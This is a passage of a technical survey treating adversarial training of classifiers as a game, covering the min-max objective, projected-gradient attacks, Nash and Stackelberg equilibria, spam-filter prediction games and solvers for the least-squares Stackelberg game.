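# Adversarial training as a game: equilibria, convergence and guarantees

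## What game do a classifier and its attacker play?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, harder to fool. For each training example, an attack algorithm searches for a small alteration that makes the current model fail, and the model then trains on the altered example with the correct label. The alterations that cause failures depend on the model, which in turn depends on the alterations used to train it. Researchers therefore treat the method as a game between a defender, who picks the model, and an attacker, who picks the alterations.

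### Adversarial examples and threat sets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the problem in image recognition in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found one, hard to see with the naked eye, for every image they tried, and called the altered inputs adversarial examples. After such changes, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a row of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Random noise is much less harmful. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time under noise that made the digits hardly readable, while far fainter deliberate changes brought its accuracy to zero.

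*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traces part of the explanation to how linear classifiers add up their inputs. A linear classifier computes a score $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the inputs. If the attacker may move each of $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. With 784 pixels, $m = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the score moves by 7.84, although no pixel moves by more than a tenth of its range. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, this attack raised the error rate of a logistic regression model (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) trained to tell 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

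Any claim of robustness must limit the attacker to a set of allowed changes to the input, called the threat set. A common choice is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, which lets each pixel change by at most $\epsilon$. This is an imperfect stand-in for the changes that should not alter the right answer. A slight rotation of a picture can fall outside it, and a large $\epsilon$ can allow too much. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is more than 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell the results apart.

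### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, which has since become the standard statement of the problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ are the model's parameters, the weights that training adjusts. The pair $(x,y)$ is an input with its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ is the probability distribution that such pairs come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from the threat set $\mathcal{S}$ to the input, and the loss $L$ measures how badly the model does on the altered input. The robust loss $\rho(\theta)$ is the average, over the data, of the worst loss the attacker can cause.

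If $L$ counts errors, the robust loss is the adversarial risk, the share of inputs on which some allowed attack succeeds. People usually care about this number, but an error count has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy instead.

The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker sees the weights before acting. It is also inside the average, so the attacker may choose a different change for every input. The inner maximisation finds the worst change for one input, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep the resulting average loss low. A small robust loss amounts to a guarantee because it bounds the damage from every change in the threat set, including changes that no one has tried.

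### One round of training

For a neural network nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly at reasonable cost, so the attack approximates it. The usual tool is the projected-gradient attack (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the threat set. At each step it computes how the loss changes with each input value, moves every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to the threat set if the move has left it:

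$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ replaces a point with the nearest allowed one. For the pixel-wise threat set, it clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 with $\epsilon = 8$, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The round ends with an ordinary gradient step on the weights, $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x^{T},y)$, where $x^T$ is the last point of the attack and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

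A logistic regression model with two inputs is small enough to follow by hand. In this example, the model has weights $w=(2,-1)$ and no constant term. The input $x=(0.5,\,0.2)$ has the label $+1$, so a positive score is correct. The score is 0.8 and the loss, $\log(1+e^{-0.8})$, is 0.371. The attack uses $\epsilon=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.2$ and, for simplicity, starts at $x$ itself.

- The loss rises if the first input falls and the second rises, so one step leads to $(0.3,\,0.4)$.
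- Another step would lead to $(0.1,\,0.6)$. Both values have now moved by 0.4, and the projection brings them back to $(0.2,\,0.5)$, a corner of the threat set, where further steps leave them.
- The score there is $-0.1$. The model is wrong, and its loss is 0.744.
- A gradient step on the weights with $\eta=1$, computed at the corner, gives $w\approx(2.105,\,-0.738)$.

With the new weights, the worst allowed change still leaves a score of about 0.05, so the model now classifies this input correctly under every allowed attack. Its robust loss on the input has fallen to 0.667. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that for a linear model like this one, a single sign step of full length $\epsilon$ finds the worst input exactly. Attacks on deep networks take many small steps because the gradient changes as the input changes.

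The weight update treats the altered input as fixed, although the attacker will respond to the new weights. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which the update still lowers the worst-case loss. PGD may also miss the true maximum loss, though Mądry and colleagues gave experimental evidence that other gradient-based attacks rarely do much better.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibria

Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that one could read adversarial training as "learning to play an adversarial game". Making that precise requires a payoff and a strategy, meaning a complete plan, for each player. The defender's strategy is a choice of weights $\theta$. The attacker's strategy is a rule $\varphi$ that assigns an allowed altered input to every labelled example, as in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020). The payoff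 $f(\theta,\varphi)$ is the average loss when the defender uses $\theta$ and the attacker uses $\varphi$.

In a zero-sum game, one player gains whatever the other loses, so a single function $f$ describes both players' interests, as in the min-max objective. In a general-sum game, each player has a separate payoff. For instance, a spammer earns money from sales and doesn't care whether the filter also blocks legitimate mail, but the filter's operator does. Adversarial training is usually modeled as a zero-sum game, although *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for dropping this choice.

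A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed strategy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(\theta^*,\varphi^*)$ that are best responses to each other:

$$f(\theta^*,\varphi)\ \le\ f(\theta^*,\varphi^*)\ \le\ f(\theta,\varphi^*)\qquad\text{for all }\theta\text{ and }\varphi.$$

The equilibrium is pure if both strategies are deterministic. It is mixed if at least one player draws a strategy at random, in which case $f$ becomes an expected loss. A defender who mixes has a randomised classifier, for example one that answers each query with a network picked at random from a set.

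In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, anticipating the other's best response, whereas a Nash equilibrium doesn't specify who moves first. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, stressed that standard adversarial training is a sequential game of the Stackelberg kind. The defender commits to a classifier, and the attacker then looks for its weaknesses. If the order were reversed, the attacker would have to alter the whole data set before seeing the classifier, and the defender would train knowing the alterations.

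Moving second is never a disadvantage here, because the second player can adapt. In symbols,

$$\max_{\varphi}\min_{\theta} f(\theta,\varphi)\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\max_{\varphi} f(\theta,\varphi),$$

and the duality gap is the right-hand side minus the left. If there is a Nash equilibrium, the gap is zero.

### Matching pennies

The smallest game with a gap is matching pennies. Each player lays down a coin. If the coins match, the attacker wins and the defender loses 1. Otherwise the defender loses nothing. We can think of the defender as having two classifiers, each with one weakness, and the attacker as having time to exploit only one. The table gives the defender's loss.

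| | Attacker plays heads | Attacker plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender plays heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Defender plays tails** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose neither player randomises. If the defender commits first, the attacker copies the choice and the loss is 1. If the attacker commits first, the defender does the opposite and the loss is 0. The duality gap is therefore 1, the largest possible. There is also no pure Nash equilibrium, since in every cell one player would gain by switching.

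Now let the defender play heads with probability $p$ and the attacker with probability $q$. The expected loss is $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. If the defender moves first, the attacker learns $p$ but not how the coin will land, and the attacker's best reply raises the loss to the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. The defender therefore chooses $p=\tfrac12$, for a loss of $\tfrac12$. If the attacker moves first, the defender's best reply lowers the loss to the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$. The attacker therefore chooses $q=\tfrac12$, and the loss is again $\tfrac12$. Because the two losses are equal, the order of moves no longer matters.

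If the defender mixes evenly, the attacker does just as well by always playing heads. But that pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, because the defender would then switch to always playing tails. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) made the same point about real attacks in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Against any fixed classifier, randomised or not, some deterministic attack is a best response. The attacker needs randomness only to keep the defender from adapting.

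### The minimax theorem, and why neural networks fall outside it

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that what happens in matching pennies happens in every finite zero-sum game: once both players may randomise, the gap is zero. The version most relevant to optimisation concerns a continuous payoff $f(x,y)$, where one player picks $x$ to minimise and the other picks $y$ to maximise, each from a convex and compact set (one with no dents or holes, bounded, and including its edges). If $f$ is convex in $x$ for every $y$ and concave in $y$ for every $x$, then

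$$\min_x\max_y f(x,y)=\max_y\min_x f(x,y),$$

and a pure Nash equilibrium exists. Convex means that the function never rises above the straight line between two of its points; concave is the reverse. Randomising helps in matching pennies because the expected loss is linear in $p$ and linear in $q$, and a linear function is both convex and concave.

A neural network's loss meets neither condition. In a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ give the same outputs, but their midpoint $(0,0)$ outputs zero for every input. If the first two settings fit the data well, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at either of them, which is impossible for a convex function. On the attacker's side, even logistic regression fails the condition, because its loss is convex in the input and the theorem requires it to be concave. This convexity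 is why the attack above ended up in a corner.

When the conditions fail, the theorem no longer rules out a gap, and some games do have one. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example $f(x,y)=(x-y)^2$, with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, which is convex in both variables. If the minimiser chooses $x$ first, its best choice is $\tfrac12$ and the loss is $\tfrac14$. If the maximiser chooses $y$ first, the minimiser copies it and the loss is 0. Randomisation closes the gap in this game too, and only the maximiser needs it. If the maximiser chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected loss is at least $\tfrac14$ for every $x$. A mixed equilibrium always exists for continuous payoffs on compact sets, even without convexity. But adversarial risk is not continuous, because it jumps when an answer changes from right to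 wrong, so the classifier's game needs its own theorems.

### Existence, convergence and robustness

Whether the game has an equilibrium, whether training reaches it, and whether the resulting model is robust are separate questions, and their answers can differ.

Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the payoff and the strategies available to each player, not on the training algorithm. Matching pennies, for example, has an equilibrium in mixed strategies but none in pure strategies. Jin and colleagues point out that a Stackelberg equilibrium, by contrast, always exists when the payoff is continuous and the strategy sets are compact. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, for general payoffs, even deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in all cases unless P = NP.

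Gradient steps need not converge to an optimum, because the gradient there may not be zero. Jin and colleagues give the example of the payoff $0.2xy-\cos y$, with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. The minimiser's best commitment is $x=0$, to which the maximiser's best replies are $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$. But at $y=\pi$ the gradient in $x$ is $0.2\pi$, so a gradient step moves the minimiser away from $x=0$.

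A weaker goal is to find an approximate local equilibrium, where neither player gains much from a small move. Such points always exist for smooth payoffs on suitable sets, if the moves are small enough. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding one is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution and that includes computing Nash equilibria in general games. Their proof needed constraints that link the two players' choices. Adversarial training has no such constraints, because the threat set does not depend on the weights. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is still PPAD-hard when each player has separate constraints. These are worst-case results about specially built functions, and they do not show that training any particular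 network will fail. Mądry and colleagues, for example, saw their training loss against PGD fall steadily.

Finally, robustness depends on how large the loss is, and the loss can be large even at an equilibrium. In matching pennies, the defender still loses half the time at equilibrium. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving the same answer for every input, which is stable but useless. Conversely, a classifier with an adversarial risk of 5% is worth having whether or not the game has an equilibrium.

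That risk is hard to measure because any particular attack gives only a lower bound on it. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classified 50.0% of test images correctly under a 7-step PGD attack, but only 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with the same threat set and weights.

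## What changes when the learner commits first and the attacker has its own goal?

Unlike the attacker in the min-max objective, a spammer needs messages that get past the filter and still sell the product. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave an early model of spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who rewrites messages. They computed a classifier that is optimal given the adversary's best strategy. Later researchers developed the idea into prediction games, in which a learner picks a model, a data provider alters the data, and each minimises its own cost.

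### A filter and a sender with separate costs

In the spam version, a filter with weights $w$ gives each email $x$ a score $w^\top x$, and a positive score means spam. The label $y$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. One player, the sender, stands for everybody who sends email and may change each $x_i$ to $x_i'$. With logistic losses and $n$ emails of equal importance, the costs are

$$\text{learner:}\quad \frac1n\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i w^\top x_i'}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

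$$\text{sender:}\quad \frac1n\sum_i \Big[\log\big(1+e^{w^\top x_i'}\big)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|x_i'-x_i\|^2\Big].$$

The sender wants all mail to score low and incurs a penalty for every change, at a rate set by $\gamma$. The learner is penalized for wrong answers and, through $\lambda$, for large weights. In this general-sum game, both players want legitimate email to score low, so their interests conflict only over spam.

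Separate objectives also remove the obstacle that kept the minimax theorem from applying to logistic regression, because this sender minimises a convex function of the altered email instead of maximising one.

### Simultaneous moves

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies the static game, in which both players move at once. It proves that a pure Nash equilibrium exists if both losses are convex and smooth, both penalties are strongly convex, and each player chooses from a bounded, closed and convex set. Real emails do not form a convex set, because a word is either present or absent, so the model lets the sender add or delete a fraction of a word.

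Knowing that an equilibrium exists is of limited use to a learner, because if there are two and each player follows a different one, both may do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and colleagues therefore found conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium. These require the two losses to have the same curvature, as the two logistic losses above do, and the penalties to be strong enough. For the cost functions above, $\lambda\gamma\ge 1$ suffices, so the less the sender is penalised for altering messages, the more heavily the learner must penalise large weights to meet this condition. This result replaced Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 uniqueness theorem, in whose proof Kanzow found an error.

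The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In repeated runs on samples of 400 emails, the algorithms always reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and still did so when $\lambda\gamma$ was as low as a quarter. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or ended at different equilibria.

### The learner commits first

A Nash equilibrium is a sensible prediction only if the sender cannot inspect the filter before writing. In practice a spammer can send test messages and see which ones arrive. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore modelled a Stackelberg game in which the learner commits to $w$ first:

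$$\min_w\ \max_{X'\in \mathrm{BR}(w)}\ \text{learner's cost}(w,X').$$

Here $X'$ is the whole set of altered emails and $\mathrm{BR}(w)$ contains the sender's best responses to $w$. This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation problem appears among the constraints of another. Such problems are NP-hard in general, even when every function is linear.

The quadratic cost of changes makes this case easier. It gives the sender exactly one best response, which satisfies

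$$x_i'=x_i-\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-w^\top x_i'}}\;w.$$

The sender moves each email in the direction opposite to the filter's weights, and moves it further if its score is high. Legitimate emails already score low, so they hardly change. With $\gamma=4$, the model's sender made about 32 word changes to an average spam email and 3 to a legitimate one.

Because the attacker's response is unique, there is no need to maximize over responses, and substituting the response turns the bilevel problem into an ordinary constrained one. That problem is still not convex. The solver that Brückner and Scheffer used finds a filter that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, but it may not be the best one.

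### Tests on real email

Both papers used the same four collections of 75,000 to 170,000 emails each: mail from a commercial provider, mailing lists, private mail and the public TREC 2007 benchmark. In the 2011 experiment, Brückner and Scheffer trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000, repeated this 20 times, and tested on the later emails in chronological order. They split each test set into 20 periods and counted a win when one filter had a significantly higher F-measure, which combines the share of flagged mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter flags.

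Over the 80 periods, the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss beat a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, 69 times and lost 6 times. The Nash filter beat the same classifier 72 times and never lost. The Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter 16 times and lost to it 14 times. Modelling the sender therefore made a large difference, but the assumed order of moves made almost none. The sender's assumed goal mattered more than the order of moves. A zero-sum Stackelberg filter, which assumes the sender wants only to hurt the learner, beat the logistic Stackelberg filter 9 times and lost to it 48 times.

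The senders wrote these emails before the filters existed, so they were not responding to the filters. The experiment measures how well each filter performs as spam changes over several years. On TREC 2007, which covers about three months, the game-theoretic filters had little or no advantage.

Brückner and colleagues also simulated a sender who plays the equilibrium strategy. The table gives the average F-measure of ordinary logistic regression and of its Nash version, with and without that sender's changes.

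| Emails | Ordinary, unaltered | Ordinary, altered | Nash, unaltered | Nash, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

On the commercial provider's mail, the Nash filter scores 0.033 lower than the ordinary filter if nobody attacks and 0.013 higher if the sender does, so it is better there only if attacks are common. On the mailing lists, it loses almost nothing. The simulated sender uses the equilibrium attack even against the ordinary filter, so a spammer who had studied that filter could do more damage than the table shows.

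Training took up to 150 times as long as for an ordinary filter, and the advantage shrank as the training set grew. The learner also needs to know $\gamma$. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from more recent emails, but its value barely affected performance on those emails, so they chose one value for all four collections.

All these games use pure strategies. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues let both the classifier and the attacker use mixed strategies. They reported a better trade-off between detection and false alarms on handwritten digits, spam and malware, including against attacks they had not assumed when designing the classifier.

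### The least-squares game

There is one version of the Stackelberg game for which researchers can compute the best commitment exactly. The learner predicts a number instead of a class, and both players use squared losses. A typical provider is a wine producer who reports chemical measurements $x$ and wants the model to predict a quality score $z$, although the true score is $y$. The provider sees the weights $w$ and chooses the $x'$ that minimises

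$$(w^\top x'-z)^2+\gamma\|x'-x\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best response and the resulting prediction:

$$x'=x+\frac{z-w^\top x}{\gamma+\|w\|^2}\,w,\qquad w^\top x'=\frac{w^\top x+\alpha z}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

The prediction is a weighted average of the honest prediction $w^\top x$ and the provider's target $z$. Large values in $w$ bring it closer to the target, because a small change in the data then moves the prediction a long way.

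With a single example where $x=1$, $y=1$, $z=0$ and $\gamma=4$, a learner who ignores the provider chooses $w=1$, which would be right on honest data. The provider changes the input to $x'=0.8$, so the prediction is 0.8. A learner who anticipates the response knows that the prediction will be $4w/(4+w^2)$ and chooses $w=2$. The provider then changes the input to $x'=0.5$, but the prediction is $2\times0.5=1$, which is correct.

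The learner's loss in this example is

$$\Big(\frac{4w}{4+w^2}-1\Big)^2=\frac{(w-2)^4}{(4+w^2)^2}.$$

The loss is zero at $w=2$, peaks at 4 when $w=-2$, and approaches 1 as $w$ goes to plus or minus infinity. Because of this peak, the loss is not convex. Gradient descent with small steps from $w=-3$ lowers the loss by moving further left, away from the solution at $w=2$.

Suppose the learner in this example doesn't anticipate the provider's response and simply retrains on the altered data each time. The weight goes from 1 to 1.25 to 1.39 and gradually approaches 2, which is also a Nash equilibrium. If the provider faces a smaller penalty for changing the data, with $\gamma=1$, retraining fails. The weight goes from 1 to 2, 5 and 26, while the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.19 and 0.04. This static game has no pure Nash equilibrium, since the learner's best response is always a larger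 weight than the one the provider has just responded to. (The existence theorem doesn't apply, because the learner's weights are unbounded.) A learner who commits first can still choose $w=1$ and secure a prediction of 0.5, the best available.

### Reaching the global optimum

With $m$ examples, let the rows of the matrix $X$ be the inputs, and let $y$ and $z$ now be the lists of true labels and targets. The learner has to minimise

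$$\Big\|\frac{Xw+\alpha z}{1+\alpha}-y\Big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|^2=\gamma\alpha.$$

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020), in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, first solved this problem to global optimality. Their method repeatedly guesses the lowest achievable loss, tests whether any $w$ can do better, and uses the result to halve the interval that contains the answer. Each test is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, and a typical run needs about 30 tests.

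Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, replaced the whole search with one semidefinite programme. A number $\mu$ is a lower bound on the loss exactly when

$$\|Xw+\alpha z-(1+\alpha)y\|^2-\mu(1+\alpha)^2\ \ge\ 0$$

for every $w$ and $\alpha$ with $\|w\|^2=\gamma\alpha$. Both the left-hand side and the constraint are quadratic. A result called the S-lemma then says that the inequality holds on the constraint if and only if adding some multiple of $\|w\|^2/\gamma-\alpha$ to the left-hand side makes it non-negative everywhere. A quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The largest $\mu$ that passes this test is the minimum loss, and the weights follow from it.

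A change of coordinates simplifies the matrix further, splitting the single large condition into small ones, roughly one per feature. The result is a second-order cone programme whose work per iteration grows like $n$ instead of $n^3$, where $n$ is now the number of features. Finding the coordinates requires one eigendecomposition of a large matrix, which soon becomes the slowest step.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoided that expense by moving the problem onto a sphere. They substituted

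$$\tilde w=\frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1},$$

which always satisfy $\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1$. The denominators cancel, leaving an ordinary least-squares problem on the unit sphere:

$$\min\ \Big\|\frac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}X\tilde w+\frac{\tilde\alpha}{2}z-\Big(y-\frac z2\Big)\Big\|^2.$$

Every finite $w$ corresponds to one point of the sphere. The only point left over, $\tilde w=0$ and $\tilde\alpha=1$, stands for infinitely large weights.

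In the example with $\gamma=4$, the problem becomes minimising $(\tilde w-1)^2$ on the unit circle. The naive choice $w=1$ corresponds to the point $(0.8,-0.6)$, with loss 0.04. The minimum is at $(1,0)$, which converts back to $w=2$.

There is an exact test of global optimality for a quadratic function on a sphere, even though a sphere is not a convex set. Write the objective as $r^\top Hr+2g^\top r$ plus a constant, where $r=(\tilde w,\tilde\alpha)$. A point $r$ on the sphere is a global minimum if and only if there is a number $\nu$ for which $(H+\nu I)r=-g$ and $H+\nu I$ has no negative eigenvalues. In the example, $(1,0)$ meets both conditions with $\nu=0$. The point $(-1,0)$ satisfies the equation with $\nu=-2$ but fails the eigenvalue condition. It corresponds to $w=-2$ and is the worst point on the circle.

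Wang and colleagues found the minimum with a Krylov method, which uses the data matrix only to multiply vectors. Such a method needs a number of operations proportional to $N/\sqrt\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, to get within $\epsilon$ of the best loss, where $N$ is the number of non-zero entries in the data. It is therefore much faster on sparse data, such as word counts.

In April 2026, Wei, Xu and colleagues applied another algorithm, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), to the same sphere problem in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*. ADMM keeps two copies of the unknown vector. It updates one to lower the quadratic loss and rescales the other to length 1, while a penalty draws them together. Each round solves a linear system with the same matrix, so ADMM needs to factorise it only once.

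The table gives running times in seconds from the three papers. The 2021 data are dense. In the 2022 and 2026 data, only one entry in 10,000 is non-zero.

| Method | 2021 test: 1,000 examples, 2,000 features | 2022 test: 15,000 examples, 30,000 features | 2026 test: same size as 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 7,496 | – | – |
| One semidefinite programme | 178 | – | – |
| Cone programme | 0.78 | 991 | 342 |
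| Sphere, Krylov method | – | 0.037 | 1.35 |
| Sphere, ADMM | – | – | 0.68 |

The figure of 0.78 seconds includes 0.41 seconds for the eigendecomposition. The 2021 paper excludes that time from its reported speed-up of more than 20,000 times over bisection; including it reduces the factor to a little under 10,000. The gain from ADMM is less certain. The Krylov method took 36 times as long in the 2026 test as in the 2022 one, although the cone programme ran faster on the newer computer. Even in the 2026 tests, the Krylov method was faster than ADMM on denser data and when examples far outnumbered features. With 90,000 examples and 30,000 features, it took 2.8 seconds and ADMM took 9.0.

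The guarantee for ADMM is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Wei and colleagues prove that its limit points satisfy the first-order conditions and conclude that they are globally optimal. That does not follow, because $(-1,0)$ in the example satisfies the same conditions and is the worst solution. ADMM converges to it when started there with a penalty parameter of 10 and its dual variable at zero. Such a start is exceptional, because a slight displacement off the axis grows with each round. On three real data sets, ADMM's final loss was within 0.01% of the cone programme's. A user who wants certainty can check the eigenvalue condition at the end.

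Wang and colleagues tested the 2021 methods, which find a global optimum, on 1,599 red wines, with simulated producers who wanted every score to be at least 6 or at least 8. These methods had a lower average error than both ordinary ridge regression and the 2011 approach, which may stop at a stationary point that isn't a global optimum.

### When the attacker has several best responses

So far the attacker has had only one best response, but a different model can produce ties. Suppose the example still has $x=1$, $y=1$, $z=0$ and $\gamma=4$, but the model now predicts 1 for inputs above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the provider leaves the input alone, the prediction misses the provider's target by 1, which gives the provider a loss of 1. If the provider moves the input to 0.5, the prediction hits the target, but the penalty for the change is $4\times0.5^2=1$. The provider is therefore indifferent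 between the two, while the learner's loss is 0 if the input is left alone and 1 if it is moved.

An optimistic formulation assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the learner's favour, and a pessimistic one assumes that it breaks them against the learner. The optimistic learner keeps the threshold at 0.5. The pessimistic learner lowers it slightly, say to 0.49, so that the move costs more than 1 and the provider strictly prefers to do nothing. In a zero-sum game the distinction disappears, because responses that give the attacker the same payoff also give the learner the same payoff.

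Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game is pessimistic in form, but their quadratic cost rules out ties that matter. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues dropped that cost and the assumption of convexity. Their attacker chooses the parameters of a probability distribution and draws new emails from it instead of editing existing ones, so several parameter settings can be optimal at once. They prove this with an example in which two settings generate the same email. The learner's loss is the same under both, so the example doesn't show a tie that would separate optimism from pessimism, though the model allows one.

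The extra generality weakens the guarantees. Benfield and colleagues solve a system of equations that a local optimum must satisfy under certain regularity conditions. A solution need not be the learner's best commitment, and the attacker's part of it need not be a best response, because the attacker's problem isn't convex either. They still report that their method made more accurate predictions on later spam and fake reviews than the 2011 method did.

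### Beyond linear models

The exact results depend on the score being linear in whatever the attacker changes. The 2011 and 2012 algorithms also work with kernel methods, which map each input to a list of features and apply a linear model to those features. But the attacker is then modeled as changing the features directly, rather than the input itself. The 2011 theorem assumes that every feature vector corresponds to some real input, which is a strong assumption for emails.

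The least-squares guarantees are narrower still, because they require a linear predictor, squared losses, a quadratic cost of changes, and a learner who knows both $\gamma$ and the provider's targets. Wei and colleagues leave other losses and non-linear predictors to future work. With a neural network, the provider's problem generally has no closed-form solution and may have several local optima, so substitution can no longer remove the inner problem. Researchers have also proposed separate attacker and defender losses for deep networks, but the least-squares proofs of global optimality do not apply to them.

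## Is there an equilibrium when neither side randomises?

Whether the least-squares game has a pure Nash equilibrium depends on the penalty for changes. Two results on the zero-sum game between a classifier and its attacker seem to contradict each other. Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020 that no pure equilibrium exists, while Pydi and Jog proved in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2021) that one does. Their games differ in a seemingly minor rule. Pinot and colleagues penalise the attacker slightly for every change, including changes that achieve nothing.

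### Two bell curves

Pinot and colleagues illustrate the game with two Gaussian distributions on a line. As a numerical example, suppose that inputs labelled $+1$ follow a Gaussian centred at 1 and inputs labelled $-1$ follow one centred at $-1$. Both have standard deviation 1, and the two labels are equally common. The attacker may move any input by up to $\epsilon=0.5$. Without an attack, the best classifier puts its boundary at 0 and misclassifies 15.9% of inputs.

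Now suppose the attacker can move every input by 0.5 towards the other class without penalty. The curves keep their shape and their centres shift to $0.5$ and $-0.5$. The best boundary between them is still 0, so the defender has no reason to change. The attacker has no reason to change either, because every input within 0.5 of the boundary already crosses it and no allowed move would cause any other input to be misclassified. This is a pure Nash equilibrium with an error rate of 30.9%.

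In this attack, the attacker moves every input, although only 15% of them go from being classified correctly to incorrectly. The other moves do not raise the error rate, but the equilibrium depends on them. They refill the strip next to the boundary with inputs from further out, so the defender gains nothing by relabelling it. Pinot and colleagues regard this equilibrium as pathological. To play it against a self-driving car, an attacker would have to alter every image the camera might receive.

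### A price for needless changes

They therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff, which becomes the error rate minus $\lambda\,\Omega(\varphi)$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The mass penalty is the share of inputs that the attacker moves, and the norm penalty is the average distance:

$$\Omega_{\text{mass}}(\varphi)=\Pr\big[\varphi(X,Y)\neq X\big],\qquad \Omega_{\text{norm}}(\varphi)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varphi(X,Y)-X\big\|_2 .$$

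The mass penalty represents a limit on how often the attacker can query the classifier, and the norm penalty represents the attacker's wish to avoid detection. The equilibrium disappears however small $\lambda$ is. The proof assumes that a classifier and an attack are best responses to each other and derives a contradiction.

- An attacker who pays for changes moves an input only if the classifier gets it right and the boundary is within reach. Under the mass penalty the input can land anywhere on the wrong side. Under the norm penalty it goes to the nearest point of the boundary and no further.
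- Consider the strip of inputs within $\epsilon$ of the boundary on the side where the classifier answers $+1$. After the attack it contains no inputs of class $+1$, because all of them have left and none have come in from further out.
- It still contains inputs of class $-1$. The classifier already gets these wrong, so the attacker leaves them alone.
- In any region where a best-responding defender answers $+1$, class $+1$ must be at least as common as class $-1$ after the attack. The strip violates this condition, so the defender gains by answering $-1$ there.

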